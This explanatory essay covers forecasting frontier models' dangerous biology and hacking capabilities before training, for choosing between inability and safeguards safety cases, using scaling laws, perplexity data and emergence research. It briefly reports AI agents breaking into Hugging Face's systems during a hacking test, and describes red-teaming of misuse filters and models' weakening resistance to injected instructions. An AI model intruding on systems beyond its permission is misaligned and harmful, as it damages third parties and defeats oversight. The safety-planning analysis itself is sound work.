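# Predicting a model's dangerous capabilities before training, to decide which safety argument to prepare

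## Why would anyone need to know a model's abilities before training it?

A capability forecast is an estimate of what an AI model will be able to do, made before the model exists. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a commercial reason to make these forecasts, because training is expensive. They also have a safety reason. A model that is good enough at biology could help a beginner produce a pathogen, and one that is good enough at hacking could break into a hospital or a power grid. The leading developers have adopted policies that make the release of such a model conditional on particular protections, which can take months to build and test.

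Suppose a developer is about to train a larger model. Its current model is below the company's threshold for dangerous biology capabilities, but biology scores have risen from one model to the next. If the larger model is also below the threshold, the company can run its tests, write up the results and release it. If the larger model crosses the threshold, the company will need filters, monitoring and evidence that both work, which it can't produce in a week. So it has to decide before training which outcome to prepare for.

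In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below the company's threshold for biological weapons but had improved on related test tasks. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after that launch to build stronger protections for its next top model before knowing whether the model would need them.

### From a plan to a released model

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and predicts each next piece. Training slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, after every batch of predictions. The pretraining loss is the average error of those predictions, so lower is better.

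Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that can carry out long tasks with tools. It mainly combines fine-tuning on examples of good answers with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. The company then releases the model, usually through an app or a programming interface. Its own employees often use the model before the public does.

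Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses a hundred million billion billion of them. Compute matters to forecasters because the developer decides roughly how much to use before training, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes a set of dangerous-capability tests that run while a frontier model is still in training, so a developer can look for these capabilities before training ends. The test results are surely better evidence than any forecast, but they arrive after training has begun, when there may be too little time left to prepare the safety argument.

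### The lines that matter

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer must change its protections or its argument for safety. Anthropic's biology threshold, CBRN-3, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic science education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI's comparable level for biology, called High, is the ability to give meaningful assistance to novices with basic relevant training.

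OpenAI has two relevant levels of hacking ability, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, a model at High can develop working attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws, or can meaningfully assist stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial plants. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human involvement, or can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

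All of these definitions describe what someone, or the model alone, could do in the world, and none of them specifies a test score. A developer may also have to act before a model has crossed any threshold. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that under the company's 2025 policy, the higher standard also applied when the company had not yet shown that a model was far enough below the threshold.

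### What a safety case contains

The argument that a developer prepares is a safety case, an idea that nuclear power and aviation used long before AI did. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as an organised argument, resting on evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which people will use it. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for an imaginary model, which they offer as an illustration and not as a sound case for any real one. It has four parts:

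- Scope: a network of a trillion parameters, pretrained with 10^26 FLOP, then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback and open to anyone with a free online account. The scope includes a buffer for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, and for some additional training. Once the model outgrows the buffer, the developer must write a new case.
- Objective: no unacceptable risk, where "unacceptable" means a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people.
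- Argument: the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it attempts to, because it stays below a list of capability red lines.
- Evidence: test results, expert consultations on where the red lines belong, reports from outside testers, and an extrapolation of how far later enhancements could raise the model's abilities.

So even a safety case for a finished model includes a small forecast. Buhl and colleagues also advise developers to sketch the argument during development and use the sketch to find gaps. To do that, developers need some idea of which argument will be available at the end.

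### Two arguments that need different work

An inability argument says that a model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) requires that the inability hold "even absent any safeguards", which makes the argument demanding. In its worked example, on hacking, the developer first picks the easiest routes to harm. One such route is a technical non-expert who, with the model's help, becomes as effective as an apprentice in cybersecurity at finding flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses tasks to test the relevant skill, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a practice system. Finally, it measures the model on these tasks and explains why failing them is good evidence that the model would fail in the real world. Most of the effort goes into designing the tasks,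 collecting human baselines and elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most the model can do.

Unlike an inability argument, a safeguards argument starts from the finding that the model can cause harm, and the developer argues that protections stop people from misusing it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) draws the same distinction between an inability safety case and a "control" safety case. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a safeguards argument for an imaginary assistant that tests have already shown to have a dangerous ability, and points out that this result rules out an inability case.

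Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, paid by the developer to defeat the protections, then tries to get the assistant to answer them, and each member's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. A separate team measures how long it takes to regain access after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the curves. An "uplift model" combines the adjusted curves with estimates of how much effort novice attackers need and how much they are willing to put in, and calculates the difference in expected harm with and without the assistant. The red team keeps testing after release, and the developer must be able to fix a growing weakness within a set time (one month in the example), before the risk passes the limit.

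This evidence is about filters, identity checks, account bans and response teams, which the developer has to build before anyone can attack them, and building them is slow. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal red-teaming method for its chemical and biological weapons filters that would match everything participants in its public bug bounty could find. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this in October, about seven and a half months later and ahead of schedule. The method was one part of a safeguards argument. Some of the work can start on an older model, though. Before Claude Opus 4 launched in May 2025, Anthropic had invited outsiders to attack the new filters while they guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic then made its safeguards argument in the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which argues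 that its protections met the company's own standard.

A developer that prepares both safety arguments in advance, each for a different range of ability, will use the one that fits the model it ends up with. Buhl and colleagues expect that the inability argument will eventually stop being valid if capabilities keep growing, and they found that the methods for making the alternative arguments are far less settled.

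### What a wrong guess costs

A developer that overestimates a model's abilities in advance may prepare protections it doesn't need. Anthropic released Opus 4 under the stricter standard before it had determined whether the model required it. The filters used extra computation and blocked some legitimate requests by mistake, and the security programme involved more than 100 controls. Anthropic thought this worthwhile partly as practice. It also observed that tests take longer to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold as the model gets closer to it, so an inability argument takes longer to make as it becomes more doubtful.

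Underestimating a model's abilities can cause delays, as OpenAI found with Astra, a model it was developing in the summer of 2026. In December 2025, the company was already planning as though every new model could reach a High level of hacking ability, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In February 2026, it deployed the first model that it treated as High. But on August 7, it announced that after tests over the previous few days, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the next level, Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, according to a White House official, the company planned to delay the release.

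Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting, and the largest planned reinforcement-learning run was on hold. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It restarted the large run on August 28, and on September 1 it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

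The missing forecast explains only part of that delay. Training also paused for two weeks because of a separate incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking test. Still, the Astra case shows why testing at the end can be too late. OpenAI's rules for a Critical model cover development as well as release, because a model with such skills could do damage from inside the training environment, so protections have to be in place before the model develops them.

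Anthropic faced a milder version of this problem in November 2026. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company had delayed a release because its misuse filters did not yet meet the standard it wanted for a more capable model.

Underestimating a model's abilities is worse than a delay if nobody catches the mistake. The developer prepares only the inability argument, that the model can't do serious harm, then fails to find the dangerous ability in testing and releases the model without adequate safeguards. OpenAI avoided this with Astra, and Anthropic with Opus 4, because both treated doubt about the model's abilities as a reason for stronger protection.

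Developers need forecasts because they can't simply prepare for the worst every time. OpenAI's December 2025 policy was to prepare every model for the High level, but eight months later a higher level was in question. The strongest protections also take too much computation to apply to everything. OpenAI put the overhead of its new monitoring system at roughly 20% of the computation it monitors.

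### What a useful forecast would have to say

To guide this choice, a forecast has to give a probability for each capability level. "Probably below Critical" could mean a 2% or a 40% chance of Critical, and a sensible company would act very differently in the two cases. A useful forecast might be 50% below High, 40% High and 10% Critical.

The forecast also has to be about a particular model after post-training. In June 2025, OpenAI warned that upcoming models would reach the High level in biology. The warning was reasonable and the company acted on it, but OpenAI didn't specify a model. The forecast should cover the model without trained refusals, since an inability argument can't rely on them, and with whatever tools and prompting users are likely to add.

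Developers also need lead time, the interval between the forecast and when the safety argument must be ready. If training takes five months and gathering evidence about the safeguards takes eight, developers need the forecast for a release decision three months before training starts. If a capability threshold requires protections during training, they need the forecast eight months before the point in training when the model could reach that threshold.

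### Loss, score and threshold

People who say that AI progress is predictable, or that it isn't, may be answering any of three questions.

Before training a model, a developer can try to predict its loss, its benchmark scores, and which capability threshold it will cross. Loss is the average error in predicting text, and developers have forecast it closely, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 in 2023. Benchmark scores depend on particular skills and on post-training, and they can change quickly. On one capture-the-flag exercise, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. Predicting which capability threshold the model will cross requires a judgement about harm in the world, and only this prediction shows which safety argument the developer will need.

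An accurate prediction of a model's loss doesn't by itself predict its dangerous capabilities. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and virology and exploit code are a small share of that text, so loss can fall smoothly while a dangerous skill jumps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment of misaligned models that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

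Judging from a score whether a model has reached a capability threshold is just as uncertain. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. It also had experts test the model against a hardened browser and operating system before rating it Critical. Someone who had predicted the perfect score a year earlier would still not have known whether Astra would reach that threshold. The template by Goemans and colleagues explicitly assumes that the test tasks represent real attacks, and the developer has to defend that assumption separately.

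## How well can pretraining loss be predicted, and what does it say about abilities?

Developers can forecast a new model's loss better than its other properties. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the losses, and extend the curve to the size of the planned model. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 with models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its training compute, and the prediction was close. Whether such a forecast helps developers choose a safety argument depends on how closely loss correlates with ability.

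### How loss is calculated

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives every possible next token a probability. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word after reading "I really like". The average over every token in the test text is the model's loss, which researchers also call cross-entropy or log-perplexity. A token given a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum before averaging, a token at 25% adds 1.39, and a token at 100% adds nothing.

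Perplexity is the number e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.39 is a perplexity of 4, so the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Loss per token depends on how the developer splits text into tokens. Suppose one model treats "chocolate" as a single token and gives it a probability of 25%, while another splits it into two tokens and gives each 50%. Both models give the whole word the same probability, but the loss per token is 1.39 for the first and 0.69 for the second. This makes it hard to compare models from different companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its loss per token look lower. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes most of the problem. The loss also depends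 on the test text, since code is usually easier to predict than prose.

### The formula, with numbers

Most forecasts of loss use a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularised in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no amount of reading makes it certain that "I really like" ends in "chocolate". A/N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training data. These terms shrink as N and D grow, respectively. To find the five constants (E, A, B, a and b), researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of data and pick the values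 that best fit the losses.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. They trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. These values give a size term of 0.083 and a data term of 0.163, so the predicted loss is about 1.94.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so compute is about 6 × N × D, or 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla. If compute increases tenfold and the increase is split evenly, N and D each grow by a factor of 3.16. The size term then falls to 0.056 and the data term to 0.118, so the loss is about 1.86, an improvement of 0.07.

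If a developer always chooses the best split between model size and data, the part of the loss above E falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −ab/(a+b), which is −0.154 with these constants. This decline is slow and regular, which makes a forecast possible. Ten times the compute removes about 30% of that part of the loss, and removing half of it takes about 90 times the compute.

The constants are less certain than their decimal places imply. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from Hoffmann and colleagues' published plots, refitted the formula, and found that the original constants fit those data badly. They also found the stated margins of error implausibly narrow, because justifying them would have taken more than 600,000 training runs and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500. The new fit put E at about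 1.82, a at 0.35 and b at 0.37. With these constants, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.97, and ten times the compute lowers it to 1.92. That is an improvement of 0.05, compared with 0.07 under the original constants. The two fits also differ by 0.13 on E, the loss that no amount of compute can remove.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that the two should grow at the same rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) recount in *Small-Scale Experiments* that developers who followed the 2020 advice trained several large models on too little text. Later work traced much of the disagreement to details that matter most in small models, such as how to count parameters and choose training settings.

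### Why small models can mislead

Developers choose those training settings, called hyperparameters, before a run. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Lourie and colleagues tested how much effort a researcher has to put into choosing hyperparameters before a scaling law becomes visible. They fitted the formula to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, checked it on models with up to 134 million, and tested it on a model with 268 million, about eight times the size of the largest model in the fit.

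With 4 combinations of settings per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, there was still too much noise to fit one reliably. With 64, a law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and the researchers needed 256 to get an accurate one. Other choices mattered much less. Six ways of counting parameters all led to a reasonable law. Reducing the learning rate during training made the predictions far more precise, but the law was recognisable without this.

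Small models need so much tuning because good settings are rare for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of including a good combination for the small model and a 73% chance for the larger one. A curve fitted to the best results from so few tries mixes the effect of model size with luck in the search.

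Models become easier to tune as they grow, so a large developer can avoid much of this trouble by starting its series of test runs at hundreds of millions of parameters, though this costs more. But Lourie and colleagues also found that careful tuning doesn't remove the limits of extrapolation, because small errors in the fit grow as the curve is extended. They recommend using small models mainly for questions such as which of two designs improves more with size.

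Even a perfectly tuned series can miss a gain that appears only in large runs, because some methods do little for a small model, or even harm it, and help more as compute grows. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. A mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parts for each token, cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP.

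A forecaster who tested the method at the small scale would conclude that it barely helps, and would predict too high a loss for the large run. The small runs could in principle reveal the growing benefit as a slightly steeper curve, but the kind of noise that Lourie and colleagues measured could hide a difference of a few percent at the small end. Predicting too high a loss is dangerous because the model turns out stronger than planned.

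Davidson describes how a company could measure this. It would train a model with its new methods at last year's compute and calculate how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match it. It would then repeat the comparison at this year's larger scale. If the new methods save more compute at the larger scale, the small runs understate what those methods can do, but the company learns this only after paying for the large run.

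### Equal loss, equal ability

Even an accurate loss forecast is useful for safety only if models with the same loss have similar abilities. According to Lourie and colleagues' summary, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained on the same data to the same loss had the same abilities, even when they differed in size, hyperparameters, architecture or tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens).

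A developer can therefore reuse test results from a model it has already trained to forecast the abilities of a smaller or cheaper one that is expected to reach the same loss on the same data. The forecast doesn't depend on how the new model reaches that loss.

The finding is of little help with a model that reaches a lower loss than any before it, because researchers can learn which abilities go with a given loss only by training a model to that loss and testing it. The scaling law can predict the next model's loss. But to predict whether that model will cross a capability threshold, a developer has to extrapolate from the abilities of earlier models, and some abilities do not change smoothly enough with loss for that.

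The condition that the data stay the same is also hard to meet, because developers keep improving their data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the publicly known training recipes and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. They found that better data had cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 12.0, and better models by a factor of 3.7.

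Patel and Han could not use loss for this comparison because the models had trained on different data, so they gave the models ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. The experiment was small compared with frontier training runs, but it shows why a table of losses and abilities goes out of date. A new training dataset changes the constants in the scaling law, and it may also change which abilities models have at a given loss.

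### OpenAI's series of losses

Until late 2026 outsiders could not check any of this against the best models, because companies kept those models' losses secret. On November 22 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's base models (models after pretraining and before post-training). In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If so, the predictor's quality is the thing to track, and Pachocki wanted developers to use it in shared safety standards.

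OpenAI measured the models' loss on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. 杨's longer Chinese account, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (2026), adds what Pachocki associated with each level. The table's middle column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct next token.

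| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: effective step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.80 | above 45% | transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
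| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | further transformative abilities, not yet known |

The first ChatGPT and a machine that solves open problems in mathematics differ by only ten percentage points in the middle column. Nobody could guess the right-hand column from that column alone. The loss figures are not comparable with the 1.94 in the worked example, because Hoffmann and colleagues used different text and tokens.

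Pachocki filled in every row except the last after people had used the models. Davidmanheim quotes Pachocki as writing of the last row, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and adding that developers may not be testing for them today. The model's makers can roughly forecast the next loss but cannot name the abilities that will come with it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) includes a remark by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the chart.

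A forecast like this gives a developer some reason to prepare stronger protections before the next model. But it doesn't include the probability that the model will reach a particular threshold in biology or hacking, so the developer can't use it to choose between an inability argument and a safeguards argument in either area.

According to 杨, Pachocki acknowledged a further difficulty with inferring ability from the scale. Nobody knows the value of E for this text, which is the loss that no model can get below. The closer a model comes to that floor, the more a small improvement may mean. If the floor were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the remaining reducible loss. If it were 0.30, the same fall would remove 15%. Refitting Hoffmann's constants moved E by 0.13, nearly twice the fall in this example.

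The series also contains a long stretch in which loss and ability came apart. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved enormously in those years. The jump in capture-the-flag scores in late 2025 happened while the loss was nearly flat. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives the main reason: loss can forecast how strong a model is after pretraining, but it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. (This is the same Kaplan who published the 2020 scaling law, now chief science officer at Anthropic.)

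### The break in early 2026

After GPT-5.2 the loss began to fall quickly. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses over time, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 per year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR now gives a range of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

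*gw's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous forum user, offers a more ordinary explanation than a fundamental change in February. It suggests that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem and put two years of accumulated research into one model in about March 2026. On this account, OpenAI by then also had much more computing power than its recent pretraining runs had used, so it could follow with several larger runs in quick succession. gw presents this as the hypothesis that others have to improve on, but doesn't claim to know that it is right. It fits the timing and explains both the long flat stretch and the fall.

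Other doubts concern the measurement. OpenAI admits that the test set is small, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact. The same post mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. A tokenizer that cuts text into fewer, longer tokens makes each one harder to predict, so an uncorrected switch could have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the early slope look flatter than it was, but it would not explain a steep fall two years later.

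The share of code in the training data may matter more. Raschka lists it among the things developers adjust, and the test set comes from a codebase, so a model trained on more code would do better on that test without improving equally at everything else. Raschka would also like to see the chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the points after February lie on the same curve as the older ones, OpenAI simply began to use more compute. If they lie below it, the company found better methods or better data.

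Anthropic's data are weak evidence of a real change across the industry. Kaplan published the company's loss curve in December, and Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. Part of the contrast with OpenAI may come from the earlier years, when Anthropic's loss kept falling and OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so nobody can compare the slopes directly.

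Techkoll describes a METR research note on two indexes that combine many benchmarks, one from the research group Epoch AI and one from METR itself. Surprisingly, neither index began rising faster when OpenAI's loss began falling faster. The note suggests that models also differ in how well they use a long output, for instance to reason step by step before answering. Improving this skill raises benchmark scores but barely changes the base model's loss. If OpenAI's earlier gains came mostly from better use of long outputs, and its 2026 gains came more from pretraining, the indexes could rise steadily through both periods. METR offers this as a hypothesis and says such notes are less reviewed than its reports.

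Whatever caused the break, it makes any forecast that simply extends the past trend over time less reliable. At the old rate, OpenAI's loss would have taken more than six years to fall from roughly 0.9 at the end of 2025 to 0.76, but OpenAI had a model at that level before the end of 2026. Falling from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 would take about three years at the old rate but five or six months at the new one, and building and testing safeguards can take longer than five months.

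Choosing the steeper line could also be wrong. gw attributes much of the speed to a backlog that OpenAI can use only once, so the fall should slow down when the backlog is gone. But according to 杨, Pachocki thinks AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining methods, and that a rapid series of fundamental advances could come as early as 2027. The line would then get steeper again.

The scaling law itself may have held throughout. It relates loss to parameters and data for a given way of training, and does not include the date. A developer knows the size and methods of its next run, so it can put those into the formula instead of relying on a trend over time. Outsiders, such as a regulator or another company, usually have only the dates.

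## Why did abilities seem to appear without warning?

A language model's loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but its scores on particular tasks may not improve as smoothly. In the early 2020s, researchers found tasks on which every small model did no better than guessing, and then a larger model did well. If dangerous abilities can appear this way, a developer could test a series of models, find nothing worrying, and prepare an inability argument for a model that turns out to need safeguards.

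### Abilities that only large models had

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of examples of abilities that seemed to appear without warning. They call an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". When plotted against training compute, the score for such an ability stays near the level of guessing up to some amount of compute, then rises well above that level. They conclude that nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the curve from the smaller models.

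One example from Wei and colleagues is arithmetic with short numbers, mainly adding and subtracting three-digit ones. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, and the ability appeared at 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, in a model with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23 FLOP for the same test. Wei and colleagues stress that the compute needed for an ability isn't fixed, since better training data can lower it.

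Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla scored no better than chance even at their largest sizes, around 5 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla. GPT-3's developers thought the network's design or training objective might be to blame, and suggested trying a different kind of model at a similar size. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the usual design, with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and it scored above chance, so the earlier failures were due to a lack of scale rather than a flaw in the design.

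Techniques can also be emergent, helping only when a model has been trained with enough compute. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering beat ordinary prompting only from about 10^23 training FLOP. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models worse at 7 × 10^21 FLOP or less and better at 10^23.

### Scores that fell as models grew

On some tasks, scores fell as models got larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find such tasks. McKenzie and colleagues tested the entries on models from several developers, trained with between 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP, and gave prizes to 11 of the 99. The tasks are easy for people. In one, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a typing error such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually copied the error, and larger ones corrected it more often. McKenzie and colleagues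 think larger models give more weight to which text is generally likely, and so less to the prompt.

Many of these trends didn't last. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, gave the 11 tasks to PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. On six tasks the scores fell and then rose again, on four they kept falling, and on one they rose throughout. The researchers speculate that each task contains an easier task that gets in the way. In the copying example, the easier task would be writing correct English. On this account, small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the easier task and get the answer wrong, and large models can ignore it.

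The recovery was often modest, and on several tasks the largest model was still no better than the smallest. But adding a single solved example to the prompt made the four falling curves flat or U-shaped, so even the direction of a trend can depend on the prompt.

Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. McKenzie and colleagues found this pattern when they tested whether models obey an instruction to ignore any instructions that come later in the text. The decline matters because a developer may rely on that kind of obedience to protect a model from instructions hidden in a web page.

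Average scores on a task can stay nearly flat as models grow because performance improves on some questions and worsens on others, which makes it look as if the models have learned nothing. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted the questions of six emergent tasks by difficulty and found that scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose with scale, while scores on the easiest rose, dipped and then climbed steadily. A forecaster who plots each difficulty group separately has a better chance of noticing these changes.

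Tasks still differ in how performance changes with scale. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that some tasks improve steadily, some level off and some get worse, and they argue that no simple family of curves fits them all.

### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023 three researchers at Stanford offered a simpler explanation for emergence. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that models improve smoothly and that the jump comes from the way researchers score them. Suppose that a task has L steps, that the model gets each step right with probability p, and that the steps are independent. If the scorer gives credit only when every step is right, the chance of success is p^L. With ten steps, this gives:

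| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of solving the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

When the model's accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 70%, its score hardly changes. A smaller gain, from 80% to 95%, takes it from usually failing to usually succeeding. The ability therefore seems to appear suddenly if you look only at the score, even though the number of wrong steps has been falling steadily.

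Small test sets make the jump look sharper. A model that solves 0.1% of tasks will most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions, the same as a model with no ability. Having few large models also makes the jump look sharper. Google had trained no PaLM model between about 3 × 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so we can't tell from the Word in Context results whether the rise between those two points was sudden or gradual.

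Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested their explanation on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored answers by the number of wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with model size rather than jumping. When they kept the strict scoring but generated many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also produced an apparent jump in image models, where nobody had reported one, by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

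Many of the claimed cases came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities there appeared under one of two scoring rules. Exact string match gives credit only for a perfect answer, and multiple-choice grade gives credit only if the correct option gets the highest probability.

The 92% figure is the share of claimed cases that used all-or-nothing scores. Schaeffer and colleagues did not rescore all of those cases to check whether the sudden jumps disappeared. They could change the score only where they had the models' outputs, which meant the GPT-3 arithmetic and some tasks with LaMDA. The figure would also be more informative if compared with the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two scoring rules, since a very common rule would account for many cases anyway.

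Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the argument. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already falling in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they considered the lack of partial credit an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps also occur on tasks where the model only chooses a category. They also could not tell from the falling loss at what scale the score would rise.

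### When the danger is all-or-nothing as well

For a safety decision, the strict score may be the right one. A ten-step attack on a computer network fails if any one step fails, and a person who gets one essential step of a laboratory procedure wrong may end up with nothing. Capability thresholds describe what somebody can achieve with the model, so the right-hand column of the table is closer to what a developer needs to know than the middle one. A model whose success rate on a real attack rises from 11% to 60% has become much more dangerous, even if its skill at each step grew smoothly.

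The scoring argument therefore gives developers a reason to look for a smoother measure, but it doesn't supply one. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected in Quanta Magazine that the 2023 paper doesn't explain how to predict which scores will jump or when, so in that sense the abilities are still unpredictable. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) likewise noted that nobody knew how to predict where the jump would come.

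To use the hidden progress for prediction, a developer has to measure it. It could divide an attack into steps, test its existing models on each step separately, extrapolate each step's success rate to the planned model and multiply the results. This would give some warning when models succeed at each step 70% of the time but the complete attack still almost always fails. The developer could instead run the complete attack many times, but with a 50% success rate per step, it would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

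The multiplication also turns a small error in forecasting skill into a large error in forecasting danger. If the forecast success rate is 95% per step but the true rate could be anywhere from 92% to 98%, the chance of completing ten steps is anywhere from 43% to 82%.

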